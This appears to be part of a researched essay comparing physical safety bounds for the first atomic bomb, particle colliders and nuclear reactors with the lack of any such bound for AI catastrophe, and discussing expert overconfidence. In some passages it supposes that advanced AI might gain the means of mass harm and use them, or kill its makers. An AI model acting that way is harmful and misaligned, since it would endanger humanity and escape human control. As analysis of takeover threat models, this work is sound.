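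Recombinant DNA adds one case without a catastrophe to a tally that already depends too much on how people count, and its biology doesn't transfer to AI. It is more useful as evidence of how experts judge risk. Like AI researchers now, and unlike the physicists of the bomb project, the biologists had no theory from which they could calculate the risk. They leaned towards caution, while NASA's managers did the opposite, so an AI forecaster can't assume that experts generally exaggerate danger or that they generally play it down. The biologists could also correct their judgment by starting under strict containment and relaxing the rules as harmless results came in, but that works only if a danger appears on a small scale before it appears on a large one.

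## Physical limits in the bomb and collider cases, and the search for an AI equivalent

The bomb physicists used their theory to argue for an upper bound on the probability of disaster, which holds if their argument is sound. Collider physicists did the same, and could also check their reasoning against billions of years of similar collisions in nature. Nobody has produced such a bound for AI catastrophe. Judging whether anybody could requires understanding how the earlier bounds worked.

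### Why the air could not burn

Most of the air is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. The physicists worried that an atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to start this fusion, and that the energy released would heat the next layer of air and so spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case against such a chain reaction in August 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar.

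A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it, so the three men compared the two rates. The gain depends on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react. Nobody had measured this, so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the figure for the most dangerous of the likely reactions. They found that the other ingredients of air, and the hydrogen in steam that a bomb might raise from the sea, could not add much energy.

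The air loses energy through its electrons, which move freely at that temperature and give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. Physicists could calculate the rate of energy loss with some confidence because it depends on electrical forces, which they understood well.

The report's safety factor is the loss divided by the gain. If it is above 1, the fire goes out. The three men found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature, even with their extravagant assumptions about nitrogen. But it shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

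No bomb of the time could heat enough air to 10 MeV for the reaction to sustain itself. The particles from each reaction travel tens of metres before giving up their energy, so the heated ball of air would have to be at least about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of roughly a million kilograms of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six. A larger hot region would also lose energy in another way, because light would stay inside it long enough to draw more energy from the electrons.

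Adrian Kent, the physicist who criticised the collider assurances, points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Konopinski and his co-authors still saw a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They thought the complexity of their argument and its weak experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated the conditions for a self-sustaining reaction and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite it.

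### "Three in a million" and "simply impossible"

The best-known number from this episode comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. It doesn't appear in the calculation. As Kent recounts it, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

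According to Scientific American, Hans Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. When Kent asked him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Kent thinks that Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected Buck's account, but can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one.

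Bethe and Compton used "probability" in two different senses. Bethe was referring to how the air would behave. Under the laws of nuclear physics, a fire either spreads or goes out, so a thousand identical tests would all end the same way. The probability in Bethe's sense was zero, because a safety factor of 1.6 means that no bombs would ignite the atmosphere, rather than a small share of them.

Three in a million makes sense only as a degree of belief that allows for the physicists having missed something. Compton could have accepted all of their physics and still been uncertain. Teller also seems to have thought of the risk as something that could change with the evidence, even though the air stayed the same. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, in July, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

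Accounts of what the physicists knew often blur this distinction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they already knew ignition was impossible when Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. That is true of the air, but some of them still wanted more work on the argument a year later, and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" before setting out to answer it.

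Estimates of AI catastrophe are degrees of belief, like Compton's figure. But Compton had a theory that, if correct, ruled out catastrophe, so his only doubt was whether the theory was correct. How much he should have doubted it depends on how often such arguments fail, which depends on the reliability of experts as well as on physics. AI forecasters have no such theory, so they are uncertain about the outcome itself.

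### The strangelet scenario

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei into each other. Before it started, the most serious concern was that it might make a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many of a heavier kind, the strange quark. Kent lists five conditions for a disaster:

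1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can also be stable.
3. Collisions at RHIC can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. A strangelet made there survives the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with nuclei, forming larger negative strangelets, until it has consumed the Earth.

The charge matters because a negative strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positive. A positive one would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an odd but harmless atom. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against conditions 1 to 3 convincing, but he thinks conditions 4 and 5 would be plausible if those arguments were wrong.

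*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, is a revised version of a report that Brookhaven's director had commissioned. They explain that strangelets are cold and dense, while heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot, so making a strangelet in one would be like "producing an ice cube in a furnace". They also extrapolated from measurements of how rarely particles clump together after a collision. Each additional particle makes a clump about fifty times rarer, and each unit of strangeness makes it about five times rarer. At those rates, a negatively charged strangelet with a mass of about twenty protons would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one was about 2 in 10³⁵.

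That figure depends on the theory of quarks, which physicists trust but can't always use to predict complicated events. They also wanted a limit that relied on theory as little as possible, and they got one from cosmic rays.

### What the Moon rules out

Cosmic rays are high-energy particles that travel through space, including some heavy nuclei such as iron. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so they directly hit its surface rock, which contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there over five billion years, at energies like those of an older accelerator at Brookhaven, and none of them turned the Moon into strange matter.

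If each of N collisions on the Moon has a probability p of starting the disaster, the expected number of disasters is N × p. Because the Moon is still there, N × p is unlikely to be much greater than 1, so p is unlikely to be much greater than 1/N. Multiplying 1/N by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper limit on the risk from the whole experiment.

However, two beams meet head-on at RHIC, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest, whereas on the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one and the debris keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, identified this as a loophole in the usual argument.

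Jaffe and colleagues divided their lunar counts by a million to allow for this. The ceiling then depended on which natural collisions they accepted as equivalent to RHIC's, because nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and all nuclei become rarer at higher energies.

| Collisions on the Moon | Energy | Count after the correction | Ceiling over RHIC's ten years |
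|---|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron | Older accelerator's | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron | Older accelerator's | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron with iron | RHIC's | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron | RHIC's | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

Jaffe and colleagues trusted the top row most, because they thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to be a fair test. The bottom row matches RHIC most closely, but it gives no assurance of safety. None of the lunar figures would apply if strangelets emerged only at rest midway between the colliding nuclei, an assumption the team considered bizarre.

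### What the supernova rate rules out

Dar and colleagues closed the loophole by considering where else slow strangelets could form. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on in space, as the beams do at RHIC. A strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas, and if the gas later collapsed into a star, the strangelet would be inside. It would then consume the star and release about as much energy as a supernova, or more.

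Dar and colleagues estimated that about 10¹⁶ suitable collisions had occurred over ten billion years in the gas that forms a star like the Sun. If each had a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet, one star in a thousand would contain one. A typical galaxy would then have two or three supernovae per thousand years in addition to the roughly five that astronomers observe. Dar and colleagues thought astronomers would have noticed an increase of that size, so they took 1 in 10¹⁹ as the ceiling for each collision. Jaffe and colleagues converted this into a ceiling of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years of operation.

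This bound could also fail if a strangelet lasted long enough to come to rest in the material around a collider, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second, but decayed long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues called this scenario "highly contrived", but accepted that it left them with no entirely satisfactory limit from observation alone. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found several ways the bounds could fail, some of them new, but added that they did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

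The bound also weakens as machines become more powerful, because equally energetic cosmic rays are rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated this effect for ALICE, an experiment then planned for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, with beams about thirty times as energetic as RHIC's. The safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller, which would raise an upper bound on the risk from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. They did not think ALICE was 53,000 times as dangerous, and they recommended finding a better argument, perhaps by counting the much more common collisions between iron nuclei. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, later used measurements from RHIC to argue that strangelet production at the LHC was severely limited.

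### Correcting for the fact that we survived

Some physicists also considered whether a collision could make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues updated an earlier count by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and found that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. That puts the chance of RHIC triggering such a collapse at 2 in 10³⁶ at most, or 2 in 10²⁶ if the count includes only nuclei as heavy as gold.

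Those tiny numbers are subject to an observation selection effect, because nobody could survive this disaster to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that our survival alone can't rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years.

For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom avoided survivorship bias by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets from Mercury to Neptune and many very old stars are still there. Vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space, needed a different argument, because anything that destroyed those objects would probably have destroyed us too. If it were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form planets late in the history of the universe, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late,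 about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that if a region was sterilised more than about once in a billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed so late would be below 0.1%. They then assumed that natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, which put the ceiling for accelerators at one in a trillion per year.

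Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its next few billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date gives no evidence of how often disasters strike. It is informative only if the disaster can also prevent later planets from forming. Kent thought this implausible for most of the listed dangers, but it is reasonable for vacuum decay, which would destroy the region where a later planet might have formed. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's date only for disasters that their other limits don't cover, chiefly vacuum decay. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. He argued that, on the most cautious assumptions, the analysis by Jaffe and colleagues supports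 only a factor of ten, which would raise the upper limit to one in ten billion per year.

### Black holes and the use of several layers

The most thorough of these arguments is about black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, spent nine months studying whether one could consume the Earth. At each stage they assumed that the previous reason for thinking the Earth was safe had turned out to be wrong.

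They expected any such black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If it didn't evaporate and had an electric charge, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. They found it very hard to reconcile a stable, neutral black hole with quantum physics. But if such black holes could exist, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay.

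How fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to grow large enough to endanger the Earth. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even very fast black holes. Yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so any distance that would put the Earth in danger would also have put the white dwarfs in danger. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible inside the stars, so errors in their assumptions would tend to overstate the danger.

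Each new collider needs its own safety analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed collider far more powerful than the LHC. They had to recalculate how many black holes it would make and how many would stay inside the Earth, and they looked for other natural processes that might have made such black holes.

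### A ceiling is not an estimate

Kent points out that the collider bounds only limit how high the risk could be. Physicists did not see something they would expect to see if the risk were above a certain level, and such an observation "tells us nothing about the actual value of the risk". Similarly, a letter that doesn't register on kitchen scales with a one-gram minimum could weigh a tenth of a gram or almost a gram. If current theory is right, Kent adds, the true collider risk is zero.

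In the table of lunar collisions, the ceiling rises from 2 in 100 billion to 2 in a million when the calculation switches from iron to very heavy nuclei. It rises because very heavy nuclei are rarer in cosmic rays, so fewer of them have hit the Moon. They may be no more likely to make a strangelet. The ceilings are also approximate, because if the probability per collision were exactly 1/N, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving all N collisions.

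The "2 in 100 million" figure for RHIC is an upper bound that physicists derived from supernovae, and nobody involved in the collider debate gave it as a best guess. The "5%" figure for AI is what a person believes after weighing everything. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from these two numbers that experts consider AI millions of times more dangerous.

Kent nevertheless thinks people should be satisfied with an upper bound on a risk only if they would go ahead knowing the true risk was that high. This is a rule for making decisions, not estimating risk, but it explains why he wanted stronger bounds for a danger he thought might not exist.

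### What made these bounds possible

The bomb and collider arguments depended on known laws. Physicists knew how fast hot electrons lose energy and how particles slow down in matter. Where they didn't know a quantity, they could often use a pessimistic value and still get a reassuring answer. For example, Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that all nitrogen nuclei that touched would react.

RHIC's designers also fixed the nuclei, the energy and the number of collisions in advance. An upgrade required a new calculation, but between upgrades the collider did not gain new abilities or react to the physicists' conclusions about it.

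For colliders, physicists had both calculations and an enormous number of natural collisions at equal or greater energy. The bomb physicists had no such natural trials for igniting the atmosphere and relied on calculation. An AI equivalent would need either a calculation that is reassuring under pessimistic assumptions or a large set of comparable trials that ended safely.

### Could evolution supply the trials?

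Evolution has produced animals with brains for hundreds of millions of years, and none has wiped out all other life. This looks a little like the cosmic-ray argument, with intelligent species in place of collisions.

But earlier animals were not capable enough to test whether such AI would be safe. No species before humans could write software or design a virus, and people worry about AI that would outdo humans at both. Relying on those animals is like testing RHIC's safety with cosmic rays far below its energy. There are also very few trials near the human level, whereas the Moon provided 10²⁸ cosmic-ray collisions.

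The arrival of humans, the most intense trial so far, also drove much of the megafauna extinct. The Moon counts as evidence for RHIC's safety only because its surface isn't pitted with lumps of strange matter. The megafauna extinctions don't show that AI would do the same, but they mean that evolution can't be used as a record of safe trials.

Selection effects weaken this record further. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that these effects either erase or heavily skew what we can learn from the history of catastrophes on Earth.

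### Could the quiet sky?

Other civilisations might have built advanced AI long before us. If such systems usually destroyed their makers and then spread between the stars, astronomers might expect to see traces of them, but they have found none.

To turn the quiet sky into a bound, we would need to know how many civilisations have built advanced AI. The number could be in the billions, or it could be zero, in which case there have been no trials to learn from. An AI might also kill its makers and never leave their planet, or leave no trace our telescopes could detect. Someone who believes civilisations are common could even find the silence worrying, since it might mean they don't last.

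Tegmark and Bostrom come closest to addressing this case. Their list of dangers includes annihilation "by a hostile space-colonizing robot race", which they treat as an event from outside, like an asteroid. Their limit of about one sterilisation in a billion years would therefore apply to other civilisations' machines arriving here, though Kent objects that such robots would be unlikely to wait for planets that had not yet formed. The limit does not apply to machines we build ourselves, because Tegmark and Bostrom say their bounds don't in general cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a certain technology.

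### Could the laws of computing?

Computation has physical limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces, could therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits per second.

This limit is far too high to rule out a catastrophe. Estimates of the human brain's computing power vary enormously, but a common rough figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, everyone alive would together perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. Under Landauer's limit, that one data centre could match this total even if each operation erased tens of thousands of bits.

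The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible at that power, however much computation the brain performs. At that rate, a gigawatt would supply 50 million brains. Today's chips may be much less efficient, but that is a limit of current engineering and could change.

A limit on computation would also have to imply a limit on harm. The ignition and collider arguments show that a destructive process can't start or can't sustain itself. An AI catastrophe doesn't require a new destructive process, since nuclear weapons and infectious diseases already exist. It is uncertain whether an AI system would gain the means to cause such harm and then use them, and no physical equation describes either step. If we assign pessimistic values to these unknowns, as Konopinski and his colleagues did for nitrogen, we would predict a catastrophe.

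A developer can still argue that a particular model is too weak to do serious damage. That resembles the argument that no 1945 bomb could heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere, but it applies only to the model the developer tested.

### What follows from having no bound

Without a bound, nobody can certify that the probability of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion, as physicists tried to do for colliders. Someone may still think a catastrophe very unlikely, perhaps because they expect progress to slow down or people to keep control. But the safety of RHIC or the first atomic bomb doesn't support those judgments about technology and institutions, so an analogy with those cases doesn't justify a tiny estimate for AI.

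The lack of a physical bound doesn't imply a high probability of catastrophe either. RHIC would have been just as safe if a thick atmosphere on the Moon had prevented physicists from using it as evidence. Recombinant DNA had no physical bound, and no epidemic followed. The Guardian reported on 10 May 2025 that Max Tegmark had called on AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before releasing highly advanced systems, and that he put the probability of such a system posing an existential threat at 90%. That figure would need support from something other than the missing bound.

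The missing bound should raise an estimate more if harmless technologies often have one. Suppose that physicists could find a bound for one in ten harmless technologies and for no dangerous ones. Failing to find one for AI would then raise a 5% estimate to about 5.5%. If such bounds are rarer, as they probably are outside physics, the estimate should rise even less.

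## Overconfident experts and faulty safety arguments

Hans Bethe called atmospheric ignition "simply impossible", and he was right. But anyone hearing this before the first bomb test would have had to consider whether the physicists might be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much that possibility should affect a risk estimate.

### The formula

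Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true, but the public needs P(X), which also allows for the chance that the experts have made a mistake.

The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is P(X | A) × P(A). The probability that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is P(X | not A) × P(not A). No other case is possible, and the two can't both occur, so we can add them:

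P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Ord and his colleagues give an example in which the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being unsound. They also suppose that if it is unsound, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is the product of these, one in a million, and the reported one in a billion adds almost nothing to it. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been unsound.

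An expert who calls a disaster impossible sets P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, to zero. This does not remove the risk that the argument is unsound and the disaster happens anyway. Allowing for that error hardly matters when the estimated risk is moderate. Ord and colleagues note that the same allowance that doubles a risk of 0.001% might turn 10% into 10.001%.

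### How often arguments fail

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity. She builds a model by choosing which planets to include and estimating where each body is now, then calculates the asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are accurate enough for the question and the calculation is correct. If each of the three has a 99% chance of meeting its condition, given that the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of being sound.

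Lord Kelvin used a flawed theory when he estimated the age of the Earth from how fast it was losing heat. He got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from inside. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

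Nobody has good statistics on how often risk assessments contain such errors, so Ord and his colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill, the median error rate across several studies was about 5% of drug administrations, and staff got the dose wrong 1–2% of the time. Risk analysts have more time than hospital staff to check their work, so Ord and his colleagues thought one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess.

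They applied this reasoning to the supernova argument for the safety of the RHIC collider, which takes about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The argument's upper bound on the risk was two in a billion per year.

These rates are rough guides at best, because they come from hospital staff and biomedical researchers rather than particle physicists, and many errors are too small to overturn a conclusion. Still, collider safety arguments have failed. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider might make one. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then relied on the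 theory that such black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. A detailed astrophysical argument for the collider's safety came only in 2008.

The colliders have still run safely. An argument can fail even if its conclusion is true, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument fails. For colliders that figure may be tiny, since a disaster would still require several unlikely things about nature to be true.

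### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which makes fusion much easier, and expected lithium-7 to be almost inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which released more tritium, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive explains. Ord and his colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general physics but left out a reaction that mattered.

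Bravo was the first of six tests in a series, and the designers had predicted a range for each one. Yields are in megatons.

| Test | Original prediction | Prediction after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
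| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five original ranges did not contain the actual yield. Ranges that were supposed to be right nine times out of ten would rarely do so badly, although Bravo and Romeo are not independent failures, because both exceeded their ranges due to the same mistake about lithium. Koon fell below its range, with about a tenth of the expected yield. After Bravo, the designers made most of their ranges much wider, and four of the five new ranges contained the actual yield.

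Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) complicates the usual account of the test by showing that the scientific staff had asked the designers for a maximum yield to use in safety planning. The answer arrived eleven days before the test and allowed for an explosion as large as the one that occurred. The commanders based the protection of their personnel on this maximum rather than on the best estimate, which was too low by a factor of 2.5.

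Even so, fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the mushroom cloud would have been nearly as large. The planners had allowed for a bigger explosion, but that did not make up for a poor forecast of where the fallout would go. A safety argument can be right about the quantity it covers while the harm comes from something else.

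In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses Bravo to question the earlier calculation about igniting the atmosphere. He thinks the public should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in that calculation. Yet at Bravo, American bomb scientists made a major error in a somewhat similar one, after more work and with better knowledge of fusion. This is a good reason not to treat the wartime argument as certain. But Bravo's designers assumed that an uncertain reaction would contribute nothing, which made the explosion look smaller, whereas the ignition physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, which made a disaster look easier. A surprise like lithium-7 would hardly have weakened the ignition physicists' argument, though a mistake about how fast hot air loses energy could have been serious.

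In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Bravo as a case of excellent scientists missing a deadly possibility "latent in nature", and fears that a superintelligent AI would discover such possibilities much faster than people can defend against them. Bravo shows that nature can surprise experts in this way, but it is not evidence of how many such surprises remain or whether any could end civilisation. Nielsen thinks it very likely that some could, but acknowledges that people with other backgrounds have very different intuitions.

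### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, the US government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk from the country's nuclear power plants. Sixty people worked on the study for three years. They used what engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of a system's parts. The analysts might start with a broken pipe, then ask whether the emergency cooling would work and whether the building would contain the radioactivity. They estimated each system's chance of failure from records of how often pumps and valves broke and operators made mistakes.

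The result was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the project that year. Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, give or take a factor of five. They calculated that accidents at 100 reactors were no more likely to kill a thousand people than a meteorite was. They admitted that they could not prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

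In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) approved of the method but found the error bounds "greatly understated". The data were often too sparse, and some of the statistics were wrong. The study also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several systems at once. If two pumps each fail one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But a single fire can destroy the cables to both pumps, so the real probability of losing both can be much higher.

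The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had also made some cautious assumptions and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. In early 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to an NRC history, the accident revived interest in the study, which had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of a meltdown. Both contributed at Three Mile Island. The study had therefore described how accidents happen better than it had described the uncertainty in its probability estimates.

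*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online discussion of the prediction, puts operating experience at the time of Three Mile Island at about 500 reactor-years, which fits American commercial plants but not the whole world. At the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one by then was about 2.5%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, one per 4,000, the chance was about 12%, so a single early accident could have been bad luck.

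By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The study's central figure implies 0.7 core-melt accidents in that time, and about a 4% chance of three or more. There were three well-known ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 4,800 reactor-years, which is just inside the study's range. Counting each of the three cores that melted at Fukushima separately gives one per 2,900, which is outside it.

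This test is also partly unfair to Rasmussen's team, because they studied American water-cooled plants and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that critics made a similar comparison after Fukushima and that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought it oversimplified.

Some analysts concluded that the study had overestimated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concludes that the core-melt estimate was most likely 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison with operating experience that included US Navy reactors, also rejects the idea that the estimate was too low. But Science Applications agreed with Lewis on uncertainty, and calculated that the study's error bars were most likely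 too narrow by a factor of 13.

Error bars that are too narrow make a small risk look smaller than it is, even if the central estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the true rate of core melts is equally likely to be ten times Rasmussen's figure or a tenth of it. The average of those two rates is about five times his figure, or one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, because multiplying the rate by ten raises the average far more than dividing it by ten lowers it.

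Later assessments have given much smaller numbers. The manufacturer Westinghouse estimated that one of its designs would have about one core melt per two million reactor-years. The physicist M.V. Ramana criticized the company over this, according to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. If there is even a 1% chance that the analysts missed something that causes meltdowns at the historical rate, the estimate should be about five times higher. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, anticipated this problem in a footnote to its report. He doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

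### Error bars on physical constants

Scientists can be overconfident even when no machine or bomb depends on their answer. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) compared published values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones, and found that the later values fell outside the original error bars much too often. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was about four times his stated margin. His 1929 recommendation of 299,796, with the same margin, was closer despite drawing on twelve fewer years of measurements.

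This is better evidence of a general tendency than Castle Bravo, because Henrion and Fischhoff examined whole series of measurements instead of picking famous failures. The physicists had good instruments and a well-tested theory, and knew colleagues would check their results. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these advantages, so there is little reason to expect their margins of error to be more accurate.

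### What the formula does to AI estimates

The size of the correction depends on the estimate being corrected. Suppose an argument about AI risk has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, there is a 5% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median answer of 5% for that event in 2026.

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for argument failure |
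|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% |
| 95% | 86% |

The lowest estimate, 0.01%, becomes about fifty times larger. The calculation is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, and nearly all of the result comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The 10% estimate barely changes. The argument of someone who considers catastrophe 95% likely could also be wrong, and allowing for that raises humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 5% to 14%. Expert overconfidence is therefore a reason to distrust extreme estimates of AI risk, including near-certain doom, rather than to raise every estimate.

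The formula applies only to estimates that assume an argument is sound. A superforecaster's estimate is usually an overall degree of belief. If she has already allowed for the ways she might be wrong, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice.

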